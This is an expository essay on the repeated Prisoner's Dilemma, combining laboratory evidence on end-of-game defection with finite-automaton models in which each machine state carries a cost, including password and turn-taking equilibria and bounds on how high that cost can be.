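Halpern and Pass want to explain why people often cooperate to the end of a game of known length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) provide detailed evidence on how often this happens in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new random partner each game. In the "easy" version, defecting against a cooperator earned 63 points, compared with 51 for cooperating. In the "difficult" version, it earned 87, and cooperating with a defector earned less than in the easy version. The students knew the number of rounds, and their points were added up without discounting.

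The table shows how often they cooperated in the first and last rounds. The "belief needed" is the probability a player must assign to the partner using grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to earn as much as always defecting.

| Version | Belief needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
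| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

In the later games of the easy eight-round version, 88% of players cooperated in the first round and only 3% in the last. Two tit-for-tat players would have cooperated in both. Some of the last-round defections were retaliation, which doesn't require counting rounds. But someone had to defect first, and in this version, pairs that cooperated in the first round usually stopped cooperating towards the end.

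Most students came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, which cooperate with a cooperator until a chosen round and then defect. In the easy eight-round version, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. A threshold strategy requires a player to keep track of the round number, which the memory charge is supposed to discourage. The researchers estimate that tit for tat was the most popular strategy early in the session, but that threshold strategies that defect only late in the game had replaced it by the end.

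Experience made these players act less like tit for tat, which is awkward for Halpern and Pass because they say that their model suits players with enough experience to know how each machine performs. The stakes were also small. At the exchange rate in most sessions, a player in the easy version gained 3.6 cents by defecting against a cooperator in the last round. For players who took that gain, the effort of counting to eight cannot have outweighed it.

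Once players expect a defection in the last round, they have a reason to defect in the one before. In the easy eight-round version, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier with every ten games. Embrey and colleagues describe similar evidence from older experiments in their online appendix. In one, by Selten and Stoecker, the average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th ten-round game to 7.4 in the 25th. In another, by Kagel and McGee, teams of two chose their moves together and tried to defect one round before they expected their opponents to.

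Embrey and colleagues also tested the common idea that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. They chose the payoffs so that cooperating required the same minimum belief that the partner would cooperate (0.41) in a difficult eight-round game and an easy four-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. The value of cooperating, given doubts about the partner, seems to explain the effect of length better than the number of steps of backward induction does. This is weaker evidence against a memory charge, since counting to eight is hardly more difficult than counting to four.

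Another reason not to treat the experiment as a refutation is that the students could look at their complete history of play after each round, so keeping count took little effort. They resembled the players with a counter in Halpern and Pass's proposed test, and a theory of costly memory also predicts that such players will defect in the last round. But if keeping count took little effort, costly memory cannot explain why so many of the students cooperated in the first round.

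### People who cooperate to the end

Some people still cooperate in the last round after hundreds of games. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. Cooperation in the final rounds declined for about a week and then levelled off. About 60% settled on threshold strategies, while the other 36 people kept cooperating to the end unless their partner defected. Throughout the experiment, between 15% and 20% of games had no defection.

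These players' own accounts suggest that they had not lost count of the rounds. In a survey after the experiment, 38 people said they had deliberately chosen never to defect first and had stuck to this even when others behaved selfishly. Of these, 33 were among the 36 whom Mao and colleagues had identified from their moves. Some mentioned fairness or their partner's welfare, others thought that cooperation would pay over such a long experiment, and some gave no further reason. From the second day on, they earned clearly less than the threshold players.

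Conditional cooperators give self-interested players a reason to cooperate for most of the game. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a rational player may cooperate if the partner is likely enough to be a conditional cooperator. A player who defects early gives up the gains from cooperating with such a partner, but one who defects near the end gives up little. Mao and colleagues simulated players who choose their thresholds by learning from past games. When 40% of the population always cooperated conditionally, defection settled mostly in the last two or three rounds and stayed there for at least 4,000 games. Without such cooperators, defection spread back to the first round. This account fits the combination of high early cooperation and late defection better than a memory charge does, and it doesn't require anyone to forget the round number.

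### Evidence that keeping track is costly

The effort of keeping track does influence behaviour in other tasks. In Oprea's *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, people carried out a series of algorithms and then stated how much they would pay to avoid repeating them. They showed a substantial aversion to complex rules.

In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2022) ran an experiment similar to the proposed counter test, but with a task for one person. Participants chose repeatedly between two options with fixed payoffs. The first option they tried always paid 0.65, and the other paid 0, 0.65 or 1 with equal probability. The best procedure is to try the second option immediately and return to the first only if the second pays nothing. An automaton needs four states to carry out the general form of this procedure.

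When participants had to remember their own choices and payoffs, fewer than half behaved optimally in a typical task, and many used rules with fewer states. When the computer kept track for them, as many as 90% behaved optimally. A distracting second task made people take twice as long to decide but had no systematic effect on the rules they chose. This suggests that they were specifically avoiding having to track states, not just reacting to a harder task.

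The memory charge therefore has some psychological support, but whether it favors cooperation depends on which strategies are simpler. In Halpern and Pass's example, players are charged for the memory needed to exploit tit for tat, but not for playing tit for tat itself. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed last round, Jones (2014, *Strategic complexity and cooperation*) made cooperative strategies more complex by making which move counted as cooperation depend on the state of the game. Participants were then less likely to cooperate and more likely to use a simpler, selfish strategy.

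## Why can even a tiny cost per state undo cooperation in an endless game?

Unlike Halpern and Pass's example, Rubinstein's 1986 model assigns a cost to every state of a machine, including the states that carry out punishments. The game has no last round, so patient players could cooperate if states had no cost. With even the smallest cost, many of the strategies that support this cooperation are no longer equilibria.

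The players choose finite automata and have lexicographic preferences, so the cost per state only breaks ties between machines with the same long-run average payoff. A player would accept a million extra states to gain a hundredth of a point per round, but would drop any state that gained nothing. Rubinstein's payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, but the reasoning also works with 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### How two grim triggers unravel

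Two players who both use grim trigger cooperate forever and each earn an average payoff of 3, so neither machine ever enters its defecting state. The table shows what happens if the players reconsider their choices one at a time before the game starts.

| Player 1's machine | Player 2's machine | Average payoffs | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 3, 3 | Player 1 drops the idle state and still averages 3 |
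| Always cooperate | Grim trigger | 3, 3 | Player 2 defects and averages 5 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0, 5 | Player 1 defects and averages 1 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1, 1 | Nobody |

The fee matters only in the first row. After that, ordinary payoffs are enough to bring about mutual defection.

When both players use grim trigger, the defecting state adds nothing to its owner's payoff. It is useful only as a deterrent, but a Nash equilibrium takes the other player's machine as fixed. Player 2's machine responds only to moves, and player 1 makes the same moves with or without the unused state. Without a cost per state, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation are equally good replies to grim trigger, so a player has no reason to drop the threat. With any cost, however small, unconditional cooperation is the better reply.

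Tit for tat fails in the same way. Two tit-for-tat players stay in their cooperating states, so either can drop the defecting state and become an unconditional cooperator, whom the other would then exploit. Harsher or longer punishments do not help, because a machine that punishes each defection for three rounds has three idle states instead of one, and its owner saves more by dropping them.

Chen (2010) objects in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* that such players simplify without considering whether this gives the opponent a reason to defect. Chen proposes a "lean equilibrium", which is a Nash equilibrium in payoffs alone that would stop being one if any player simplified. Two grim triggers qualify because the only smaller machines have one state, and these either always cooperate, which invites exploitation, or always defect, which provokes permanent punishment.

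Chen's players behave sensibly if opponents can see and respond to a simplification, as when a country publicly disbands its army. In Rubinstein's game, the players choose their machines at the same time and cannot inspect each other's, so keeping an idle state does not affect the opponent's choice. A player who could show its machine to the opponent would have a reason to keep the idle state as a threat.

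The unravelling under very small fees also depends on players being almost sure that they will never need to punish. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the opponent always defects and a 99% chance that it uses grim trigger. Grim trigger then averages 2.98 per round and unconditional cooperation 2.97, because grim trigger's defecting state limits the loss against an opponent that always defects. A fee below 0.01 per round for that state would no longer be a reason to drop it.

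### When players can drop states during the game

Rubinstein's solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It requires that neither player would want to replace its machine at any point during play, given that the other machine continues from its current state. Because the fee for each state is due in every round, a player gains by dropping a state once its machine will no longer use it. Each machine can therefore contain only states that it keeps returning to. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that degenerate when people do not use them regularly.

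Muhammad and Joseph give a short proof that lasting mutual cooperation is never a semi-perfect equilibrium. Once both machines cooperate in every round, either player can switch to a single-state machine that always cooperates. In a semi-perfect equilibrium, both players must therefore already have such machines. But a player facing one does better by always defecting, which also takes only one state.

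Two kinds of outcome remain. Either both players always defect, or they take turns exploiting each other. The simplest version of turn-taking uses this machine, which Rubinstein calls "Give and Take" in his later essay:

| State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Defect | Give | Take |
| Give | Cooperate | Take | Take |

One player starts in Take and the other in Give, so their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0 and both average 2.5. Against this machine, a player who always defects averages 1 and one who always cooperates averages 1.5. A machine needs at least two states to average 2.5, and no machine can average more. Each player also threatens to stay in Take and keep defecting if it doesn't receive a gift. The fee doesn't remove this threat, because the machine needs the Take state anyway.

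The players need not take equal turns. If one player exploits the other in a share *a* of the rounds and is exploited in the rest, they average 5*a* and 5(1 − *a*). The share can be any fraction between 1/5 and 4/5, because both players then earn more than the 1 they could secure by defecting. One player can average 3.75 and the other 1.25 in equilibrium, although they cannot both average 3. In versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma where taking turns gives the players no more than mutual defection does, only mutual defection remains possible in equilibrium.

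### Why no other cycle is possible

Two finite machines eventually repeat a cycle of moves, and Rubinstein's proof restricts what this cycle can contain.

In equilibrium, no machine enters the same state twice within a cycle. Suppose that player 1's machine is in the same state in rounds 3 and 7 of a 12-round cycle. It would respond to the same moves in the same way both times, so player 2 could repeat rounds 3 to 6 forever or skip them every time. Repeating them is better if player 2's average payoff in those rounds is above the cycle's average, and skipping them is better if it is below. If the two averages are equal, player 2 can repeat those rounds with a machine of only four states. Rubinstein applies this argument to the earliest repetition in the cycle, where player 2's existing machine must have more states than it would need to repeat those rounds.

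The players must also switch actions at the same time. Suppose player 2 cooperates in rounds 5 and 6, while player 1 cooperates in round 5 and defects in round 6. Since no state repeats, player 2 has a separate cooperating state for each round, and uses the second only to keep count. Player 2 could save a state by merging the two and moving to the next state when player 1 defects.

*Complexity Considerations* (Rubinstein, 1998), a chapter of *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, compares this to two paratroopers, one who must jump after counting to 100 and one who must jump after counting to 101. The second can avoid counting by watching the first and jumping right after. *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games*, from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, adds that the first paratrooper, who is afraid of jumping, can then stay in the plane because nobody is checking the count.

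Since each player has only two actions and both switch at the same time, there are two kinds of cycle. The players either always make the same move, so each round is mutual cooperation or mutual defection, or always make opposite moves, taking turns to cooperate.

The remaining case is cooperation in cycles where both players make the same move in each round. In a semi-perfect equilibrium every state belongs to the cycle, so a machine has no separate punishment state and can respond to a defection only by jumping to another point in the cycle. For example, if the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, each machine has one cooperating and one defecting state. A player who defects in a cooperative round earns 5 instead of 3. The other machine then either moves to its defecting state, as it would have done anyway, or stays in its cooperating state, where the player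 can exploit it again. Always defecting therefore averages at least 3 instead of 2.

In a longer cycle, the jump could deter a defection by skipping rounds that are better than average for the defector. Rubinstein shows that this cannot work for every cooperative round. If it did, following the jumps from one cooperative round to the next would eventually lead back to an earlier one. The skipped rounds would then add up to one or more complete cycles with an average payoff above the cycle's own, which is impossible.

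Semi-perfect equilibrium is a demanding standard. The option to replace a machine is part of the definition of equilibrium, not a move in the game, so the model does not count the complexity of knowing when to replace it. Rubinstein points out in his 1998 chapter that if players could freely change machines in every round, they would need only one state at a time, and all the complexity would move into the rule for when to change. A player who drops a state after round 2 has to know that round 2 is over, and machines use states to keep track of that.

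### Cooperation that starts with punishment

If players choose their machines once and cannot change them, ordinary Nash equilibrium is the appropriate standard, and full cooperation can survive a small fee. The players have to use their punishment states at the start of the game, so that neither can do without them. The following machine does this:

| State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
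|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |

Two copies of this machine defect for two rounds and then cooperate forever. The first two rounds don't affect the long-run average, so both players average 3. A player who defects during the cooperative phase earns 5 in that round, but then needs two rounds of mutual defection, earning 1 in each, to restore cooperation. A player who does this repeatedly averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.33.

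The defecting states are no longer idle, because the opponent's machine cooperates only with a player who has just defected twice in a row. Muhammad and Joseph call such an opening a password. A machine with a single state for both defections would see the opponent defect each time and respond the same way each time, so it would never leave that state to cooperate. The player therefore needs two defecting states and one cooperating state, and cannot average 3 without all of them.

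The number of opening defections the password needs depends on the payoffs. With only one, a player who always defects would average (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as a cooperator, but with one state instead of two. Rubinstein's essay sets T at 4 instead of 5, so one opening defection is enough. The textbook uses three opening defections and discounted payoffs. Defection is then deterred if 5 + δ + δ² + δ³ < 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³, which holds for δ above about 0.54, and if the fee is small. Players who discount lose from the opening, since they earn 1 instead of 3 in each of its rounds.

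These machines are not a semi-perfect equilibrium. After the opening, neither player needs the defecting states any more, so a player who could change machines would drop them. Cooperation would then break down, as it does with grim trigger. So whether a tiny cost per state destroys cooperation in this model depends on whether players can commit to keeping the ability to punish after they have demonstrated it.

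Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, show that both machines in a Nash equilibrium must have the same number of states. Against a machine with *m* states, a player can get the highest possible payoff with *m* states or fewer, by tracking the opponent's current state and playing the best move for it, so any extra states are wasted. In addition, if one player makes the same move in two rounds, the other player's move must also be the same in both. These conditions hold for any preferences that favour higher payoffs and fewer states, not only for lexicographic ones.

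In the Prisoner's Dilemma with lexicographic costs, the equilibrium payoffs lie on one of two lines. On one line, the players have equal averages between 1 and 3, from cycles of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. On the other, they take turns exploiting each other and their averages sum to 5. Without a cost per state, the folk theorem allows a region of payoffs, including averages of 4 and 1.5, for which the second player cooperates in every round. With the cost, the second player would keep only a single state that always cooperates, and the first would then defect in every round.

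Rubinstein and Abreu call this change a "striking discontinuity" because the set of equilibria shrinks abruptly as soon as complexity matters at all. The cost per state does not single out cooperation, since mutual defection, full cooperation and the mixtures between them are all still equilibria. The result also assumes that players do not randomise over machines. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that this assumption is essential.

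### Charging for transitions as well

In the password equilibrium, each machine uses all of its states but not all of its transitions. The transition from state 3 back to state 1 after a defection is never used, because nobody defects once cooperation has begun. In *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, Banks and Sundaram (1990) assume that players first maximise their payoff, then minimise the number of states, and finally minimise the number of transitions. In the only Nash equilibria that remain, players play a stage-game equilibrium in every round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means constant defection.

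*Complexity Considerations* outlines the proof as an exercise for readers. A machine needs at least one arrow for each state, or it could not reach all of them. It needs a second arrow out of a state only if its next state depends on what the opponent does. In equilibrium the opponent always makes the expected move, so the second arrow goes unused and the player removes it. Each machine then plays a fixed sequence of moves, whatever the other does. Since no move affects the opponent's later behaviour, each player chooses the best move for the current round.

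This charge also eliminates turn-taking. A player in Take waits there until the opponent cooperates. If the opponent always cooperates on time, the arrow that makes the player wait is never used, so the player can remove it to avoid the charge. The player then moves on to Give whatever the opponent does, which leaves the opponent no reason to cooperate.

Chen interprets the number of transitions as a measure of how much a player has to monitor the opponent. On this interpretation, Banks and Sundaram's result applies where monitoring takes effort, as when a buyer inspects each delivery. A buyer who is certain that the deliveries are good stops inspecting them, and the supplier can then send worse goods. If a bad delivery is obvious without inspection, the buyer saves little effort by ignoring it, so there is less reason to penalize a transition that responds to it.

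### Why the models disagree about tit for tat

Two tit-for-tat players can be in equilibrium in Halpern and Pass's model but not in Rubinstein's. Rubinstein's automaton needs a second state to record a defection, whereas Halpern and Pass's machine receives the opponent's last move as input.

| | Rubinstein | Halpern and Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 state | No charge |
| Tit for tat | 2 states | No charge |
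| Grim trigger | 2 states | Charge for memory |
| Saving from replacing tit for tat with always cooperate | 1 state | Nothing |
| Cooperating until a known last round, N, and then defecting | At least N states | Charge for memory |

In both models, two tit-for-tat players never have to retaliate. Players in Rubinstein's model give up the ability to retaliate because keeping it has a cost. They keep it in Halpern and Pass's model, where it has no cost.

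The results disagree because they use different machines and charge for different things, not because the games differ in length. If Halpern and Pass's players used Rubinstein's automata and paid for each state, they would drop their defecting states even in a game of known length. In an endless game, a charge for memory would give two patient tit-for-tat players no reason to switch strategies. Tit for tat would also survive if Rubinstein's automata could see the opponent's last move when choosing an action, because it would then need only one state, the same as unconditional cooperation.

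A fee per state can even create cooperation if punishment requires no states. In another chapter of Rubinstein's 1998 book, two players decide in each round whether to continue or stop. They earn 3 each if both continue. If one stops alone, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both stop they get 1 each. The game ends as soon as either stops, and this serves as the punishment without requiring any states. Stopping in the last round gains 2 points, but requires a machine that can count to that round. Over 20 rounds, this takes 19 more states than never stopping, so never stopping is an equilibrium if the fee per state is at least 2/19, or about 0.11 points, over the whole game.

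Which cost model is right depends on the player. Someone answering a letter can reread it, so reacting to it requires little memory. A firm that keeps a legal department in case a partner breaks a contract is, like Rubinstein's players, paying for a response it may never use. Halpern and Pass's general framework could represent either case.

Cooperation also depends on what players can observe about each other's plans. Rubinstein's 1998 chapter analyses a repeated game in which player 1 decides whether to trust player 2, who can honour the trust or betray it. Without trust, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 honours the trust, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 betrays it, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. Patient players with lexicographic costs can sustain honoured trust if they can observe each other's plans in every round. With the same payoffs and costs,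 permanent distrust is the only equilibrium if player 1 learns player 2's plan only after trusting.

### Rubinstein's view of the model

Rubinstein had many reservations about his 1986 model. He called the number of states a "fairly naive" measure and suggested that others might take the complexity of the transitions into account, as Banks and Sundaram later did. He thought economists still had considerable work to do to find measures suited to economic questions. He also found it somewhat artificial to describe a person as a machine. In his model, past use does not make a state easier to maintain. Rubinstein chose lexicographic preferences mainly for simplicity and thought a trade-off between payoff and complexity might be more natural.

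Muhammad and Joseph prove that every equilibrium with a positive cost per state is also an equilibrium with lexicographic costs. Letting players weigh payoffs against the number of states therefore cannot bring back the cooperation that the lexicographic model rules out, as long as costs depend on the number of states and the machines are deterministic. The choice to count states matters much more than the choice of lexicographic costs, as the comparison with Halpern and Pass shows.

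In his essay on bounded rationality, revised in August 2026, Rubinstein compares a model to a story, which can clarify concepts and offer one possible explanation among others. He says economic theory is not meant to predict the future. He thinks a good model of bounded rationality should describe a way of reasoning that makes sense and has some connection with what people do. Some critics call such models arbitrary, and he replies that every model makes very special assumptions, including models that assume full rationality.

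He therefore treats the two surviving forms of cooperation as examples of two social arrangements. In one, people take turns giving, and they keep giving because they might otherwise receive nothing later. In the other, they first show that they can punish and then cooperate fully. On this reading, the model highlights the weakness of threats that nobody has to carry out, but it does not predict how often people or machines will cooperate.

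## How large can the cost per state be before cooperation disappears?

Rubinstein's cost per state only breaks ties between machines with equal payoffs. With a larger cost, a player may accept a lower payoff to use fewer states. In a November 2026 paper, Muhammad and Joseph model this trade-off by subtracting λ for every state from a player's long-run average payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, lasting mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium as long as λ is at most 1/3. Equilibria in which the players take turns exploiting each other remain possible up to λ = 1.

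### What any positive cost removes

When states are free, the folk theorem allows infinitely many pairs of average payoffs, but any positive cost per state λ leaves only finitely many. A player can always switch to the one-state machine that always defects, which earns at least 1 per round, so an equilibrium machine with c states must average at least 1 + λ(c − 1). No player can average more than 5, so c is at most 1 + 4/λ. At λ = 0.1, for example, no equilibrium machine has more than 41 states. Only finitely many machines are within this limit, so they can produce only finitely many pairs of average payoffs.

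Payoffs only slightly above that of mutual defection also disappear. Every equilibrium except mutual defection requires each player to use at least two states, so each player's payoff must average at least 1 + λ per round. A 30-round cycle with one round of mutual cooperation and 29 of mutual defection averages about 1.07. At λ = 0.1, the extra 0.07 is less than the cost of a second state.

The payoffs that remain lie on the two lines that Rubinstein and Abreu found for lexicographic costs, since every equilibrium with a positive λ is also a lexicographic one. That restriction depends on how many moves the players have. *Finite automata equilibria with discounting* (1992) shows that duplicating the moves of the stage game restores the whole folk theorem when complexity costs are minimal. For instance, if there are two equally good ways to cooperate, players can use the difference between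 them to track their place in a cycle. At a fixed λ, however, the number of equilibrium payoffs is finite even with duplicated moves.

### The password machine

The machine that sustains cooperation at the highest cost per state generalizes the one that defects twice and then cooperates. It defects for N rounds, then cooperates for as long as the opponent does, and starts over after any departure from this pattern. It has N + 1 states. When two copies play each other, both defect for N rounds and then cooperate forever, so each player gets R − λ(N + 1).

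Suppose one player uses this machine and the other always defects. The defector earns P in each of N rounds, then T when the machine cooperates, and then the machine starts again. The defector's average payoff is therefore (NP + T)/(N + 1), and always defecting takes only one state.

No other small machine does better. As in the version with two defections, a player needs as many states as the machine itself has, N + 1, to give the password and then cooperate. A player with fewer can at best exploit the machine each time it cooperates, as the constant defector does. Two password machines are thus in equilibrium if

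R − λ(N + 1) ≥ (NP + T)/(N + 1) − λ,

which rearranges to

λ ≤ [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)].

For N = 2 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equilibrium yields 3 − 3λ and always defecting yields 7/3 − λ. Both yield 2 when λ = 1/3.

| Opening defections (N) | States | Average from always defecting | Highest λ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.333 |
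| 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.36 | 0.164 |

A longer password makes constant defection less profitable but requires more states. Muhammad and Joseph show that the best N is one of the whole numbers on either side of r + √(r² + r), where r = (T − R)/(R − P), or 1 if that value is below 1. Here r is 1 and the formula gives 2.41, so the candidates are 2 and 3, which are equally good.

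They also prove that no other pair of deterministic machines can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher λ. By Rubinstein and Abreu's structure theorem, each machine in such an equilibrium passes through all but one of its states once, in a fixed order, and then stays in the remaining state for the cooperative phase. When the opponent defects, the machine moves from a defecting state to the next state, so it can't defect forever against a constant defector. Against that opponent, a machine with n states must cooperate at least once every n rounds. Always defecting therefore averages at least P + (T − P)/n, which is what it earns against a password machine with n states.

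The limit of 1/3 is fairly high, since mutual cooperation earns only 2 points more per round than mutual defection and each state can cost up to a sixth of that difference. But the players also have to agree on a password, and at λ = 0.1 every N from 2 to 17 gives an equilibrium. If one player defects twice before cooperating and the other defects three times, they never reach mutual cooperation. In every third round, the first player cooperates while the second is still defecting, and both machines start again. The first player averages 2/3 per round, less than it would get by always defecting, and the second averages 7/3.

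Players who do share a password can recover from an accidental defection, which two grim triggers never could. With N = 2, the player who defects by mistake earns 5 and the other earns 0, and the next round reverses these payoffs. Both machines are then back at the start, so they defect together twice and then resume cooperation. Each player earns 7 points over the four rounds instead of 12.

### Taking turns at higher costs

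Two players who take turns with the two-state "Give and Take" machine get 2.5 − 2λ each. A player who switches to always defecting gets 1 − λ, which is better only if λ is above 1.5. A player who switches to always cooperating gets 1.5 − λ, which is better if λ is above 1.

At a fee of 1.1, a player would give up the ability to retaliate and accept payoffs of 0 and 3 in alternate rounds. The other player would then always defect. For general payoffs, the alternating pair is an equilibrium for fees up to the smaller of (T − R)/2 and (T + S)/2 − P, if that value is positive.

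With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, costs between 1/3 and 1 rule out lasting mutual cooperation but still allow turn-taking. The order is reversed in Halpern and Pass's version of the game, where T = 5, R = 3, P = −3 and S = −5. One opening defection is then a sufficient password, because always defecting against it averages only 1, and cooperation survives up to λ = 2. Turn-taking averages 0 and survives only up to λ = 1. A high cost per state therefore doesn't always favour exploitation over cooperation. Cooperation can survive a higher cost when mutual defection is very bad and the temptation to defect is small.

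Players who take turns keep using both of their states, so whenever the alternating pair is a Nash equilibrium, it is also semi-perfect. Mutual cooperation is never semi-perfect when the cost per state, λ, is positive, because players would drop their password states after the opening. At λ = 0.1, dropping them raises a player's payoff from 2.7 to 2.9 per round.

### Which limits are proved

Muhammad and Joseph prove that if the cost per state, λ, is above R − P, which is 2 in the example, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. In any other equilibrium, each player has at least two states, so their combined payoff is at most 2R − 4λ. Each player could get at least P − λ by always defecting, so their combined payoff must also be at least 2P − 2λ. Such an equilibrium can therefore exist only if λ ≤ R − P.

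The upper bound is lower for semi-perfect equilibrium, where turn-taking is the only alternative to mutual defection. Turn-taking gives the players T + S between them instead of 2R, so the same calculation limits λ to (T + S)/2 − P, or 1.5.

| Outcome | Highest λ with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Status of Muhammad and Joseph's result |
|---|---|---|
| Every payoff pair in the folk theorem | 0 | Proved |
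| Lasting mutual cooperation, Nash | 1/3 | Proved |
| Lasting mutual cooperation, semi-perfect | None above 0 | Proved |
| Anything except mutual defection, semi-perfect | Between 1 and 1.5 | Bounds proved, exact value of 1 conjectured |
| Anything except mutual defection, Nash | Between 1 and 2 | Bounds proved, exact value of 1 conjectured |

The general conjecture is that no other machines outlast both the password machine and the alternating pair as the cost per state rises. Muhammad and Joseph support it with a computer search that covered all pairs of machines with up to two states and some with three, for five sets of payoffs. The search is limited evidence about machines of arbitrary size.

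For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, though, a short argument proves the conjectured limit of 1. The two machines in an equilibrium have the same number of states, and the player with the lower average payoff gets at most 3. Moving from one state to three costs this player 2λ and gains at most 2, so cooperation above λ = 1 would require both machines to have exactly two states. One state must cooperate and the other defect, because if both chose the same action, one state would be enough.

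Above λ = 1, each player must also average more than 1 point above what any one-state machine would earn in its place. Always defecting earns at least 1, so both players average more than 2. Their combined average is at most 6, so neither reaches 4, and no one-state machine can earn 3 or more against either of them. A machine that starts by defecting must therefore keep defecting against a constant defector. Two such machines would defect forever, so at least one must start by cooperating. That machine must defect in the next round whatever the opponent does, then wait for the opponent to cooperate before cooperating again. Otherwise, either a one-state machine would earn at least 3 against it, or it would defect forever after the first round. These rules describe Give and Take. A second state adds at most 1 point against Give and Take, so it is not worth its cost when λ is above 1.

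### What the hostile opening costs

In Muhammad and Joseph's model, a longer password lowers a player's payoff only by requiring more states, but players who discount also lose 2 points in each opening round of defection. Their payoffs are easier to compare with λ if the discounted total is multiplied by 1 − δ, so that a constant payoff of 3 is still worth 3. On this scale, N rounds of mutual defection followed by permanent cooperation are worth 1 + 2δ^N. At δ = 0.9 and N = 2, this is 2.62, or a discounted total of 26.2 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout.

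*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) analyses a discounted game with a fee per state, in which both players use the same machine. If the players ever cooperate in equilibrium, the machine must start by defecting. The fee rules out states that equilibrium play never reaches, so the machine can punish only by returning to a state it already uses. The opponent's future payoff falls after a round of mutual cooperation and rises after a round of mutual defection. If the machine started by cooperating, its worst state for the opponent would therefore come directly after a cooperative one. The opponent could defect in that cooperative round without being punished, because the worst state was already due to come next.

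With a payoff of 5 for defecting on a cooperator, a single opening defection is not enough. Repeating it would cost a defector only 2δ, which is less than the 2 points gained. At least two are necessary, so players who share a machine can't get more than 1 + 2δ² before costs. For passwords of length N, the equilibrium condition becomes

λ ≤ (δ^N/N) × [2 − 4/(1 + δ + … + δ^N)].

The table compares the highest λ for the best password with the limit for turn-taking.

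| Discount factor (δ) | Best N | Highest λ for password machines | Highest λ for turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 2 or 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

If δ is the chance of another round, δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. The largest cost per state that still allows cooperation is then about a third lower than with long-run averages. At δ = 0.7, or just over three rounds on average, it is one seventh of the long-run-average level. No password works if δ is 1/2 or less, and grim trigger also fails in that range, even when states cost nothing.

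Impatience hurts turn-taking less because turn-taking needs no opening. Turn-taking can even give a higher average payoff than the password when both are equilibria. At δ = 0.9, the password gives a payoff of 2.62 − 3λ, while turn-taking gives the two players an average of 2.5 − 2λ. Turn-taking therefore has the higher average payoff once λ is above 0.12, although password machines remain an equilibrium up to 0.21. When payoffs are long-run averages instead of discounted sums, cooperation gives more than turn-taking wherever both are possible.

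Discounting can also rule out intermediate levels of cooperation. Van Veelen and García calculate the range of payoffs possible with each number of opening defections. In a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6, the range is about 2.13 to 2.20 with one opening defection and about 1.55 to 1.72 with two. When both players use the same machine, no equilibrium gives them a payoff between 1.72 and 2.13, however small the cost per state.

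In a game of known length, the opening takes up a fixed share of the rounds. Two password machines with N = 2 earn 56 points each over 20 rounds, an average of 2.8. Over six rounds, they average 2.33, less than the 2.5 from taking turns. The password machines average more than turn-taking only in games longer than eight rounds.

A known last round also gives players a reason to defect in it, but doing so requires counting. Over 20 rounds, a player who gives the password, cooperates until round 19 and then defects earns 58 points instead of 56, but needs 19 states instead of three. The gain is 0.1 per round and the 16 additional states cost 16λ, so counting brings no net gain if λ is at least 0.00625. A player who always defects uses two fewer states than the password machine but earns only 44 points, or 2.2 per round instead of 2.8. Always defecting therefore brings no net gain if λ is at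 most 0.3.

For any λ between 0.00625 and 0.3, two password machines are therefore an equilibrium among deterministic machines, and the players cooperate in 18 of the 20 rounds. If states were free, they would defect in all 20. The same cost per state that removes cooperative equilibria from an endless game can create one in a game of known length. It must be high enough to discourage counting rounds, but low enough that the gain from the password exceeds the cost of its states.

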